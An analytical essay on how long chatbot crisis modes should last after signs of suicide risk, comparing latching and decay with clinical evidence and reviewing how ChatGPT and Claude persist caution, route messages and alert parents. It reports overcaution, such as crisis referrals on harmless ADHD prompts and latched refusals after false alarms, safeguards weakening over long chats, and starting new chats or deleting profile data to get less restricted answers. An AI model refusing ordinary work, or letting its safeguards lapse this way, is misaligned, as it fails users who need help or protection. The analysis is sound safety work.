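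In all this research, people were answering clinicians or taking part in studies, often with support at hand. These findings give good reason to think that a chatbot can safely ask one plain question, but less reason to think it can safely ask again every few turns. Repeating the question would also add little evidence, since someone who hid suicidal thoughts at turn 10 will probably hide them again at turn 15.

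## When to leave the mode: latching, decay and signs of recovery

A system that enters a crisis mode also needs a rule for leaving it. The simplest rule is latching, in which the mode stays on until something explicitly resets it. The main alternative is decay, in which the estimated risk and the caution tied to it fall gradually as time passes without new evidence.

### What latching does to false alarms

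Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and its errors are independent. A harmless conversation of *n* messages then has a 0.999^*n* chance of avoiding a false alarm. For 200 messages this is 82%, so if the mode latches, the other 18% of conversations end up stuck in it. The table also gives figures for a detector that wrongly flags one message in 100.

| Harmless messages so far | Locked in, 0.1% false alarms | Locked in, 1% false alarms |
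|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

The bottom row matters if the latch applies to a whole account, because someone who sends 20 messages a day reaches 1,000 in 50 days. By then, even the better detector would have locked almost two-thirds of the users who were never in danger into crisis mode.

Now suppose that each message sent during the mode has a 10% chance of ending it. False alarms start as easily as before, but each lasts only ten messages on average. In the long run, entries and exits balance, and the share of harmless messages that fall under the mode is:

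0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 1%

A random exit also releases people who are still in danger. If 10% of such a user's messages set off the detector, the same formula gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1), so the mode would cover only half of their messages.

| Chance of exit per message | Average length of a false alarm | Harmless messages in the mode, long run | Messages from users in danger in the mode, long run |
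|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (latching) | No end | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 100 messages | 9% | 91% |
| 2% | 50 messages | 5% | 83% |
| 10% | 10 messages | 1% | 50% |
| 50% | 2 messages | 0.2% | 17% |

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because false alarms cluster on people such as novelists, users with a dark sense of humour and nurses who ask about doses. Suppose 2% of users get false alarms on 4% of their messages and everyone else gets them on about 0.02%, so the average is still 0.1%. Latching would now lock in only 6% of harmless 200-message conversations, but it would lock in nearly all of those from the 2%. Even with a 10% chance of exit per message, those users would spend 29% of their messages in the mode, compared with 0.2% for everyone else.

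### Why a hospital alarm can latch

Makers of medical devices face the same choice. IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarm systems in medical electrical equipment, distinguishes latching from non-latching alarm signals. A latching signal continues after its triggering event ends, until someone deliberately stops it, whereas a non-latching signal stops by itself when the event ends.

If a patient's heart pauses for a few seconds while the nurse is in another room, a non-latching alarm may have gone silent by the time the nurse arrives. A latching alarm would still be sounding, but it would also keep sounding after a false alarm caused by a loose electrode. Many bedside monitors therefore let hospitals latch the alarms for life-threatening heart rhythms and leave the others non-latching. A monitor can also log a brief event without continuing to sound. Similarly, a chatbot could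 note that the user said something worrying without changing every later reply.

Latching works in a hospital because a nurse checks the patient and resets the alarm. A chatbot often has nobody to reset its crisis mode, since the user may not know that the mode is on and human reviewers see only a small share of conversations. Without a reset, a latched mode lasts as long as the conversation or the account.

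### A model of decay

A simple model of decay assumes that at any moment a user either is or is not in acute danger. People who are not in danger enter it at an onset rate *e*, and people who are in danger leave it at a remission rate *r*, both measured per hour. The average spell of danger then lasts 1/*r* hours. If *p* is the probability that a user is in danger now, then without new evidence it changes at this rate:

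change in *p* per hour = *e* × (1 − *p*) − *r* × *p*

The two terms balance when *p* equals *e* / (*e* + *r*), which is the long-run share of time that such a user spends in danger. Call this baseline *b*. From a starting estimate *p*₀, the estimate after *t* hours is:

*p*(*t*) = *b* + (*p*₀ − *b*) × exp(−(*e* + *r*) × *t*)

The gap between the estimate and the baseline has a half-life of 0.69 / (*e* + *r*) hours. With a baseline of 0.15% and spells that last two hours on average, the half-life is about 1.4 hours. An estimate of 30% would fall to 18% after one hour, 7% after three and 1.6% after six.

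Latching amounts to setting the remission rate to zero, as if danger never ended, while forgetting everything at the next message amounts to setting it extremely high. A developer using this model has to choose a rate between these extremes, and evidence can inform that choice.

In the model, the estimate decays with the hours elapsed, whereas many systems count turns. Forty turns about a spreadsheet might take 80 minutes, in which case an estimate of 30% would still be about 15% at the end. If the same turns were spread over a week, the estimate would have returned to the baseline. A system therefore needs to track elapsed time to apply the right amount of decay.

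### Leaving at a lower threshold

If a chatbot enters and leaves crisis mode at the same 5% threshold, its tone would change with every message when the estimate moves back and forth between 4.8% and 5.2%. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which here means using a lower threshold for leaving the mode than for entering it. A thermostat does something similar when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21.

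If the mode began when the estimate reached 5% and ended when it fell to 2%, small fluctuations around 5% would no longer switch it on and off, but the mode would last longer. In the example above, the estimate takes nearly two hours to fall from 5% to 2%, and anyone flagged by mistake would also spend that time in the mode.

The action threshold alone doesn't justify a gap between the thresholds for entering and leaving the mode, since a response that does more harm than good at 4% should stop at 4%. Hysteresis makes sense if switching does harm or if the estimate is too noisy to trust from one message to the next. Both are plausible for a change of tone. A sudden return to a businesslike tone may seem cold to someone who has just confided in a chatbot, and some ChatGPT users resented switches they could not predict. Neither reason applies much to withholding information, because users notice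 that only when they ask for it.

### How long an acute crisis lasts

*Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors* (Kleiman, Turner and colleagues, 2017) used short phone surveys to track suicidal thoughts in 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year and 36 psychiatric inpatients. In both groups, more than a quarter of the ratings differed from the same person's rating a few hours earlier by at least one standard deviation of that person's ratings.

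Hopelessness and loneliness also changed within hours. Both tended to be high when suicidal thoughts were strong, but after accounting for the strength of those thoughts at one survey, neither feeling helped predict their strength at the next. A clear statement about suicide may therefore be a better guide to a user's next few hours than general signs of despair.

Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking*, studied 105 people who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. For six weeks, participants rated their desire and their intent to kill themselves five times a day, and every ten minutes during some hours. Severe intent (8 or more out of 10) lasted about three hours on average before dropping to a lower level, and moderate intent lasted a little over one hour. Current intent predicted later intent for only two to three hours, while current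 desire predicted later desire for about 20 hours.

Estimates of these durations depend heavily on how often researchers ask. Coppersmith and colleagues estimated that severe desire lasted 9.5 hours when they used only the surveys spaced hours apart, and 1.4 hours when they used only the closely spaced ones. Two short spells can look like one long one when surveys are hours apart. In the decay model, an estimate of 30% takes about 17 hours to fall to 5% with the longer duration and about two and a half hours with the shorter one.

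The study also did not measure suicidal behaviour, so it can't show how long the danger of an attempt lasts. Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues interviewed 82 patients in Innsbruck within three days of a suicide attempt (*The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, 2009). Nearly half said that their first current thought of suicide had come ten minutes or less before the attempt, and three-quarters had decided within the last ten minutes. A smaller group had been thinking about it for a day or more. In India, Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues found a median duration of 30 minutes, and almost a quarter of cases took more than two hours (*Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*). Means Matter's *When?* describes a study of people who nearly died, in which 24% had decided less than five minutes before the attempt and another 47% an hour or less before.

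People may remember these intervals as shorter than they were, or play down how long they had planned. But *Rapid intensification of suicide risk preceding suicidal behavior among primary care patients* (Bryan, Allen and colleagues, 2023) found similar results with a different design. The study followed 2,744 patients of American military clinics for a year. Of the 52 who reported an attempt, including attempts that they or someone else had stopped, 30 said their suicidal thoughts or planning had begun on the day of the attempt or later. The patients still had to recall dates from up to six months earlier, and a third of the original group had no follow-up data.

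Studies of the interval between a first thought of suicide and an attempt matter more for entering the mode than for leaving it. They show how fast a crisis can move, but setting a decay rate requires knowing how long the danger lasts in people who do not make an attempt, which these intervals don't measure. If some people go from a first thought to an attempt in ten minutes, a system that has left the mode must be able to re-enter it at the next message.

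Some crises develop slowly. *Clarifying the Pathway to Suicide* (Millner, 2015) found that people took most of their planning steps within 12 hours of an attempt, but the vast majority of steps within two weeks. A mode that discarded all earlier evidence after three hours could not track someone whose planning went on for days.

### A slower risk underneath

In their studies of daily life, Kleiman and colleagues also found that stable differences between people accounted for 53% of the variation in suicidal thoughts among people who had attempted suicide and 67% among inpatients. Someone whose suicidal thoughts have eased this afternoon may therefore still be more likely than most people to have a crisis tomorrow.

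In the decay model, such a person has a higher onset rate. Among Coppersmith and colleagues' participants, low intent lasted about 17 hours on average before it rose. If each rise lasted two hours, their intent would be raised about 10% of the time, far above the 0.15% baseline in the earlier example. If a trigger means a 30% chance that the user is like them and in acute danger now, the estimated chance of acute danger should settle near 10% of 30%, or 3%, after a day.

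| Time since the trigger | Estimate if everyone returns to 0.15% | Estimate with a raised baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| 1 hour | 18% | 19% |
| 3 hours | 7% | 8% |
| 6 hours | 1.6% | 4% |
| 24 hours | 0.15% | 3% |

The two versions hardly differ for the first three hours, but after a day they differ by a factor of 20. The 10% is only a rough guide, because it counts any intent rated 4 or more out of 10 and the researchers recruited people who had recently been suicidal.

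The raised baseline should fall over time, and the best evidence on how fast comes from patients discharged from psychiatric hospitals. *Time to suicide after psychiatric inpatient discharge*, a Swedish study, cites pooled rates of about 2,950 suicides per 100,000 person-years in the first week, 2,060 in the first month and 494 over one to five years. *Early Post-Discharge Suicide in Mental Health Patients* counted 826 patients in England and Wales over 20 years who died by suicide within a week of discharge, just over half of them in the first three days.

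The risk then stays high for a long time. Psychiatric News (2017) reports that a meta-analysis by Chung, Large and colleagues of 100 studies found an overall suicide rate after discharge of 484 per 100,000 person-years, more than 40 times the global rate. The researchers warn that assessing patients individually might mislead clinicians into regarding some of them as low-risk.

Rates per person-year can make the danger in a single week look larger than it is. A rate of 2,950 per 100,000 person-years means that about one patient in 1,800 dies by suicide in the first week. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* notes that discharged patients are more severely ill than other people, which may explain much of their risk. These figures support a baseline that falls over weeks or months, but they don't show how high it should start, because most chatbot users whose messages raise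 concern have never been in a psychiatric hospital.

The evidence supports a fast component of decay on top of a slow one. The fast component is better measured, with a half-life somewhere between one and seven hours. Nobody has measured the slow component in chatbot users.

### "I was joking"

A user's retraction, like the passage of time, is a reason to lower the estimate. Like a "no" to a direct question, though, it is weak evidence if many people in danger would also take the remark back. If half of the users in danger and 95% of those who are not would say "I was joking", the retraction has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53, and lowers an estimate of 30% only to 18%.

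Research on patients gives reason for caution about relying on a denial of suicidal thoughts. Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs (2003) reviewed the charts of 76 patients who died by suicide in hospital or soon after leaving it. When staff last asked about suicidal thoughts, 78% had denied them. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how often patients who were not in danger denied such thoughts. But even if all of them did, a denial would have a likelihood ratio of 0.78, and would lower a 30% estimate that someone is in danger to no less than 25%.

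Patients on a ward may have more reason than chatbot users to hide their thoughts, since an honest answer can delay their release. Psychiatric News (2018) describes 128 people who survived self-inflicted injuries, 29% of whom denied that they had attempted suicide. Those who denied it were over ten times as likely as the rest to go home instead of to inpatient care. Some were probably telling the truth, but psychiatric staff noted suspicious circumstances in about 40% of the denials.

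A "no" can also depend on the wording of the question. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 332 people said they had never seriously thought about killing themselves. When researchers then showed them a list of specific thoughts, 14% chose "I should kill myself" or "maybe I should kill myself". Other people never raise the subject. According to *Suicidal Communication Prior to Suicide in Children and Young Adults*, Swedish health records mentioned suicidal communication or an earlier attempt for only 29% of the children and 46% of the young adults who died by suicide.

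Clinicians can look at other signs when a patient denies suicidal thoughts. In *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment*, Berman studied 157 patients who died by suicide, some of whom had denied such thoughts when last asked. Most of the 157 had a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts, and their charts commonly recorded anxiety or agitation and trouble sleeping. A chatbot could likewise weigh a retraction against the rest of what the user has written.

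A user can sincerely retract a statement of suicidal intent and still be in danger. In interviews for *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, 12 of 15 people who had attempted suicide described the decision as sudden, and several were still torn when they made it. Someone in that state might sincerely say in the morning that the crisis is over and be back in crisis by the evening.

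A specific explanation is stronger evidence of a false alarm than a bare denial. If a user replies that the worrying sentence is a line from the play they pasted in earlier, the system can check whether the line is there. Suppose 40% of false alarms but only 2% of true cases would come with an explanation that fits the conversation this well. The likelihood ratio is then 0.05, and an estimated 30% chance of a real crisis falls to about 2%.

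A sign of recovery, such as "I called my sister and she's coming over", makes acute danger less likely but also suggests that the earlier alarm was right. The fast component should therefore fall while the slow one stays the same or rises. If the user instead explains convincingly that the alarm was a mistake, both should fall.

Saltz and Leibowicz write that a person can have both risk factors and protective factors, such as close relationships, reasons for living and treatment. A user who mentions a daughter's birthday next week may have a reason to live and still be in despair. *Real-Time Monitoring of Non-linear Suicidal Dynamics* describes a patient who gave up a plan to attempt suicide because it was her husband's birthday, then made an attempt four days later.

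### Latching, decay or both

The strongest argument for latching is that silence and reassurance are weak evidence of safety. People in danger can deny it, suicidal thoughts can return within a day, and a chatbot has no way to check on someone who has changed the subject. A chatbot can also hurt a user by going back to work on a spreadsheet as if nothing had happened. In *The forever decision* (2024), a Dutch study of people who had survived a suicide attempt, most participants said that others had not taken their suicidal thoughts seriously enough, and the user might get the same impression.

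One reason to let crisis mode decay is that suicidal thoughts are far more common than suicide. *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide* followed 1,000 referrals to general psychiatry in Scotland. Suicide during the episode of care was very rare, but 47% of the patients reported suicidal thoughts, so a permanent flag for such thoughts would have covered almost half of them. Most alarms among chatbot users are false, so a permanent flag there would mostly cover people who had never been in danger.

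The arguments for latching and for decay are both reasonable because they apply to different responses. Latching makes the most sense for precautions that hardly affect a safe user, while decay makes the most sense for responses that appear in every message. A model can therefore combine the two and let each part of the mode fade at its own rate.

Helpline reminders should fade quickly. In the earlier illustration, the threshold for first giving a helpline number was 0.5%. If repeating the number helps only a tenth as much and annoys the user just as much, the threshold for repeating it is almost 5%. With the raised baseline in the table above, the estimate drops below that after about five hours. New evidence could justify another reminder at any time. A changed tone should fade at a similar speed, because it affects every reply and a user who has recovered may find it patronising.

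Caution about dangerous detail can last longer. Withholding such detail protects a person in danger as much on the second day as on the first, and most safe users never ask for it. After a day, the estimate is still 3%, above the illustrative threshold of 2%. If the raised baseline has a half-life of a month, which is a guess, the estimate will take nearly three weeks to fall below 2%. After a weaker trigger, with an initial estimate of 12%, it would fall below 2% in about five hours.

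| Part of the mode | What it does to a safe user | How it might fade |
|---|---|---|
| Gentler tone | Changes every reply | Within hours |
| Helpline reminder | Annoys more with each repeat | After one showing, unless new evidence appears |
| Withholding dangerous detail | Matters only if the user asks for it | Over days or weeks |
| Notifying someone | Can't be undone | Happens once, so there is nothing to fade |

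Suppose the user with the spreadsheet had written "my friends would be better off without me" instead of complaining about a deadline. Forty turns and 80 minutes later, the chatbot could have returned to its usual tone for the spreadsheet work. When the user asked about painkillers, it could give the dosing interval printed on the packet, because that information protects people, and ask how they were feeling now. It would still withhold details that have few ordinary uses.

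The mixed design works badly for people like nurses, who trigger more false alarms than most users and ask for the kind of detail that the slow component withholds. Each new false alarm could restart three weeks of caution. A system could reduce this problem by recording which alarms turned out to be false and giving less weight to the next one of the same kind. It would have to do this carefully, because a nurse can also be in danger, and a plain statement of intent should count in full however many earlier alarms were false.

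## How long caution lasts in deployed assistants

In the decay model, caution fades over hours. Most of the designs that OpenAI and Anthropic have described instead end it at an existing boundary in the software, such as the next message or a new chat. The table below shows how much the choice of boundary matters, using the hypothetical detector from the latching example, which flags 0.1% of harmless messages and 10% of messages from a user in danger.

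| Caution lasts for | Harmless messages covered | Messages from a user in danger covered |
|---|---|---|
| The flagged message only | 0.1% | 10% |
| The rest of a 20-message conversation | 1% | 60% |
| The rest of an account's first 1,000 messages | 37% | 99% |

If caution lasts one message, a false alarm hardly matters, but nine in ten messages from a person in danger get no extra care. Extending caution to the life of the account covers almost everything that person writes, but also more than a third of what everyone else writes.

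### One message at a time

Caution lasts the shortest time in the safety router that OpenAI began testing in September 2025. Nick Turley, quoted by Willison, said the router works "on a per-message basis", so the message after a flagged one goes back to the default model unless the router flags it too.

"Per message" describes how long a switch lasts, but not how much of the conversation the router considers. OpenAI had said earlier that month that its router chose a model based on the context of the conversation. If the router weighs the whole conversation each time, a disclosure at turn 5 could also send turns 6 to 20 to the careful model. If it mostly weighs the latest message, a person who confides something and then writes "ok, thanks" returns to the default model. OpenAI's announcements don't make clear which is closer to the truth.

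The trigger also widened, from signs of acute distress in OpenAI's plan to "sensitive and emotional topics" in Turley's statement. The Decoder reported on one user's technical review, which found that ChatGPT often sent harmless emotional or personal prompts, and questions about its own persona, to the stricter model. A low threshold is easier to defend when caution lasts for one reply, because a false alarm affects only that reply. But this also causes more switching, which many users resented. ChatGPT told users which model was active only if they asked.

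A safeguard that shares a system with a commercial feature can be removed for reasons unrelated to safety. In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router, which switches between models automatically, for free and Go users but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI said in a notice quoted by Gizmodo that the change was "to maximize choice". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* gives other likely reasons. Reasoning models can take minutes to answer, and a source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily users. The router had also raised the share of free users who used the expensive reasoning models from under 1% to 7%. OpenAI justified the loss of distress routing by citing the new default model's better safety scores.

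### For the rest of the conversation

Anthropic's system prompts contain rules that, once triggered, apply for the rest of the conversation. After Claude refuses a request for child safety reasons, it must approach every later request in that conversation "with extreme caution". This rule appears in the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 and, word for word, in the July prompt for a newer model, which is included in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026).

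The rule takes effect when Claude refuses, whether or not the refusal was right, so one mistaken refusal makes Claude extremely cautious for the rest of the conversation. But Claude must refuse a later request only if someone could use the answer to groom or harm a child, and few ordinary requests come near that. Latching works best in situations like this, where most wrongly flagged users lose little and a miss could be terrible.

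Under the other rule, which concerns eating disorders, once a user seems to have an unhealthy relationship with food, Claude should avoid exact advice on eating or exercise "anywhere else in the conversation". That excludes specific numbers, targets and step-by-step plans, even ones meant to support healthier goals, because Anthropic thinks the details could encourage disordered eating. The rule doesn't change Claude's tone or affect other subjects, so it resembles the slow-fading part of the mixed design, in which a system withholds some details long after its tone has returned to normal.

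The prompt doesn't define "signs", and it gives no way to lift the restriction before the conversation ends. Suppose a user mentions at turn 3 that they have been skipping lunch, and at turn 60 asks how much protein their father needs after an operation. Read literally, the rule forbids the assistant from giving a number. Still, a long-lasting restriction suits eating disorders better than suicidal crises, because an eating disorder usually lasts for months or years, while severe suicidal intent can pass within hours. The bigger weakness may be that the restriction doesn't carry over to the user's next conversation, when the disorder is still present.

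Anthropic doesn't state how long its rule about distress and information that could be used for self-harm applies. Both prompts instruct Claude to watch for mental health problems that become clear only as a conversation develops, and to respond with consistent care throughout. Claude therefore has to judge how to treat the painkiller question forty turns after the deadline remark.

Some of the guidance changed between April and July:

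| Instruction to Claude | Opus 4.7, April 2026 | Opus 5, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme caution after a child-safety refusal | Yes | Yes |
| No precise diet or exercise guidance after signs of disordered eating | Yes | Yes |
| Withhold information usable for self-harm from someone who mentions distress | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid safety assessment questions in a suspected crisis | Yes | No |
| Put the wellbeing of a person in crisis before the task | No | Yes |
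| Raise a concern without recounting the conversation | No | Yes |
| Judge weapons requests by the conversation's cumulative output | No | Yes |

The Opus 4.7 prompt includes an instruction to avoid safety assessment questions, and following it could lower Claude's score on VERA-MH. The Opus 5 prompt dated 24 July doesn't include that instruction or anything else that would stop Claude from asking a user directly about suicide.

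The new instruction not to recount the conversation may make a distressed person less likely to feel cross-examined. It could also make a false alarm harder to correct, because a user Claude has misread may not learn which remark caused the concern.

Under the weapons rule, Claude should stop helping if the steps add up to a weapon design, even if a summary of an earlier session shows that it has already helped. The prompt also includes a rule that an emotional appeal should not reverse a correct earlier refusal, but it has no equivalent rule for an incorrect one.

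*Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes a narrower rule that Anthropic has also written, for Claude Fable 5.1. Once Claude has declined to reproduce a lyric, it keeps declining "narrower or reworded versions" of the request for the rest of the conversation. The refusal doesn't carry over to other requests, so a mistaken one blocks only one song. A crisis rule could likewise keep withholding a dangerous detail however the user words the question, without treating the next question about a spreadsheet or a cough as suspect.

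Fable 5.1's prompt also changed how Claude may end a difficult conversation. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, notes that Anthropic removed instructions telling Claude never to ask a person to keep talking and not to repeat that it is willing to continue. Breunig doesn't know why but suggests that the old rules may have caused abrupt endings or reduced use of the product. Without them, Claude can more easily keep a conversation open with someone in crisis, as clinicians recommend, but can also more easily encourage dependence.

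Other rules about persistence may be unpublished. Fable 5.1's published prompt no longer mentioned a tool for ending conversations. When Willison asked the model about the tool, its reply described further blocks of instructions, including some on memory and past chats.

### Persistence that nobody designed

A conversation can stay in something like a crisis mode even if no rule requires it. Everything earlier in the conversation, including the language model's own replies, can influence what it writes next. After a false alarm, that text includes both the remark that caused it and the worried reply. In Anthropic's prefilled tests, models tended to stay consistent with earlier replies that they took for their own. If Claude has answered the deadline remark as a disclosure, that answer makes the painkiller question look more dangerous too.

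The same effect also applies to OpenAI's router. The careful model's reply stays in the conversation after the router switches back to the default model, so the default model's next reply can adopt its tone.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) shows how useful lasting caution can be. Between January and late February, testers posing as teenagers tried three Claude models. When they signalled a crisis, Claude offered help and held firm even if they pushed back or tried to change the subject. It also tended to consider earlier signs of distress when a later question looked innocent by itself. When one tester described symptoms of serious psychosis and refused to get help, Claude made clear that it would not keep engaging. Common Sense Media praised that response, though some clinicians would worry about ending a conversation with someone so unwell.

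The assessment gives examples instead of counts, so it doesn't show how often Claude held firm. The testers also played people who really were in trouble. If Claude had misread a user's first remark, the same firmness would prolong a false alarm despite the user's every attempt to correct it.

Caution can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade over long ones. For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. By October, OpenAI reported that a newer model stayed safe more reliably in long conversations involving requests for self-harm instructions.

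Both effects can occur in the same conversation, and neither tracks the user's risk. An old remark may keep influencing replies after the danger has passed, while the rule that should govern a dangerous request loses influence. Information about elapsed time may also be missing. Anthropic's system prompt gives Claude the date at the start of a conversation, but unless the software also marks the time of each message, forty turns in an hour look much like forty turns over a week.

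As a partial remedy, Anthropic can attach a reminder to a user's message to help Claude keep following its instructions over a long conversation. Repeating instructions helped the leading models in Kalinich and colleagues' long transcripts. But a reminder only reinforces the rules and adds no evidence about whether the user is still in danger.

### Notes that outlast the chat

A new chat removes the earlier text and much of the caution that came with it. Common Sense Media found that Claude refused questions about harmful substances from testers who had shown signs of suicidal thoughts, but often answered such questions in a new chat. This happened even with memory turned on, because its memory carried over some things between chats but had gaps on safety topics. Starting a new chat is therefore an easy way for a user flagged by mistake to leave crisis mode, but it also removes a protection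 for users in danger.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries in ChatGPT, which are short, factual notes about earlier warning signs. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them in a later chat only if they bear on a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes "only for a limited time". Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the system should create a note and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

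OpenAI tested its updates, which included new training as well as the summaries, on conversations designed to be difficult. It reports these improvements in how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The announcement gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave users with very different products. If the figures describe a rise in the share of safe responses, that share must have been two-thirds or less in long self-harm conversations before the update, because a higher share could not have grown by half. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability on a different set of hard long conversations, so results on one such set are a poor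 guide to results on another.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A fair number of summaries could still be flawed, since the accuracy average would be about the same if two-thirds of them scored 5 and one-third scored 3. An error in a summary may also do more harm than an error in a reply, because the user can object to a reply but may never see the summary.

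OpenAI doesn't state how long "a limited time" is or how often the system writes a note about someone who was never at risk. Outsiders need both figures to estimate how many people have a mistaken note on file. For a harmless user who sends 20 messages a day, the table gives the share they would send while a mistaken note was on file.

| Each note kept for | One needless note per 1,000 messages | One needless note per 10,000 messages |
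|---|---|---|
| One day | 2% | 0.2% |
| One week | 13% | 1.4% |
| 30 days | 45% | 6% |

A stored summary doesn't necessarily change ChatGPT's replies. In OpenAI's tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries, which is good evidence that the summaries rarely intrude on ordinary conversation. The tests don't show what happens when a nurse with a mistaken summary asks about doses, because that request might seem serious enough for ChatGPT to use the summary.

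### Do parental alerts depend on an account's history?

In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for 13- to 17-year-olds' accounts. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive alerts about suicide, self-harm and, since September, eating disorders. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, tested how long a conversation has to continue before an alert arrives.

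Testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They played four teenagers in crisis, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. OpenAI aims to alert parents within an hour, but none of the parent accounts received an alert.

Alerts did arrive during the institute's longer tests:

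| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent from a 13-year-old's account | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists thought warranted a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Parental alerts | 2 | 2 |
| Timing | Three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure | Within the hour of testing on each topic |

The institute infers that alerts depend more on weeks of accumulated history than on how serious a statement is. If so, a teenager who had used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a crisis for the first time without triggering an alert. Requiring a history would reduce false alarms, but it would be a poor way to handle explicit statements, which are strong evidence even in a first message.

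The tests support this inference only weakly, because the accounts also differed in how long they had been linked. OpenAI told the institute that alerts start working about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and some of the new accounts had been linked for less time. In ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI says that most of the testing may have ended before the controls were active, which would make the findings inaccurate. The institute replies that other accounts had been linked for more than three hours. Fowler (2026), writing for the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, adds that alerts also failed well after three hours. Neither article says how many tests took place before and after the three-hour mark.

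The dates raise another doubt. The suicide alert after the launch came from a test on 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began, so the account may have had days of history instead of weeks. The eating-disorder alert came from a test on 11 September, one day after OpenAI switched on alerts of that kind, so earlier tests could not have produced one however much history the account had.

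Chance may also have played a part. The longer tests produced four alerts from 792 prompts that warranted a crisis resource, or about one in 200. Suppose the new accounts sent 300 comparable messages in total, which is a guess. If every message had the same one-in-200 chance of causing an alert, whatever the account's history, there would be about a 22% chance of seeing no alerts at all. The calculation is crude because ChatGPT did not repeat an alert once it had sent one, but it shows that four alerts are too few to rule out chance.

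A better test would link accounts for several weeks, use half of them only for homework and half for sensitive topics, and then make the same disclosure on all of them. The institute reports no such test. Its results do show that a parent can't rely on an alert after an explicit disclosure, at least on a recently linked account. The three-hour delay is a serious gap in itself, because parents may link the accounts on the same evening they become worried.

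The institute also checked the replies for referrals. Psychiatrists had judged that 201 of 390 mental health prompts warranted one. After the launch, ChatGPT gave a crisis line, a named kind of professional or a general medical resource in 74% of those cases, slightly less often than before. For prompts about suicide and self-harm, the rate was 88% both before and after.

After the launch, ChatGPT suggested a trusted adult in 94% of the responses, up from 87%. But only 13% of its replies to the serious prompts contained a question, down from nearly all of them. With fewer answers from the user, a system has less evidence for deciding when to enter or leave a crisis mode. The two rounds took place weeks apart, so these shifts could be due to a change in the underlying model rather than the new teen settings.

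According to ABC News, Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews. It still gave ChatGPT its worst rating for children, so the funding does not seem to have softened its assessment.

### Testing for caution that lasts too long

These tests mostly measure whether caution ends too early or never begins. None measures how many harmless requests the assistant refuses after a false alarm.

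In the October assessment, ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the experts thought that none of them needed one. The cause may be caution left over from the crisis prompts in the same set of tests, or simply a low threshold for referrals on that topic. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports no comparison with accounts given only ADHD prompts, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

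Liu and colleagues came closer to a direct test by comparing full conversations with the latest message alone, and they found more false alarms with full conversations. However, their control conversations involved severe distress rather than jokes or figures of speech.

To measure directly how long caution lasts, researchers could write pairs of conversations that are identical except that one contains a remark like the one about the deadline and the other a neutral complaint. After 5, 20 or 40 ordinary turns, the user would ask the same harmless question about medication. The difference in refusal rates would measure how much caution remained, and comparing the delays would show how fast it faded. Detecting a rise in refusals from 5% to 10% by the usual statistical standards would take about 430 conversations of each kind at each delay. A model can produce the replies in a few hours, so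 companies could run this test before every release.

Researchers should also include real disclosures, followed by the same turns and the same question. A model that retained nothing from more than five turns back would do very well on the first test but badly on this one.

### The privacy of a stored risk note

Caution that lasts across chats requires a record, and a record that someone seemed suicidal is among the most sensitive a company can hold. The user may have meant to confide only in that conversation. A hacker, a court or a relative who shares the account might gain access to the record. The record may also be wrong, and people who know such records exist may stop mentioning how they feel.

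OpenAI's answer is to limit the notes, which it describes as narrow in scope, temporary, separate from ChatGPT's general memory, and for use only when a serious safety concern arises. Companies also already store the conversations themselves. Common Sense Media reports that Anthropic extended its retention period from 30 days to five years and by default uses conversations to train future models.

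The second reply is only partly convincing. A risk note is meant to change how an assistant answers a question about painkillers, which an archive of old chats doesn't normally do. The note also reduces a long, ambiguous conversation to a short statement that is easier to find and to misunderstand.

Letting users see and delete the notes would answer much of the objection but weaken the protection. Claude keeps a profile of each user, and the user can read, edit or delete any part of it. Common Sense Media considers this a privacy benefit but also a risk, because a teenager can delete information and then get less restricted answers.

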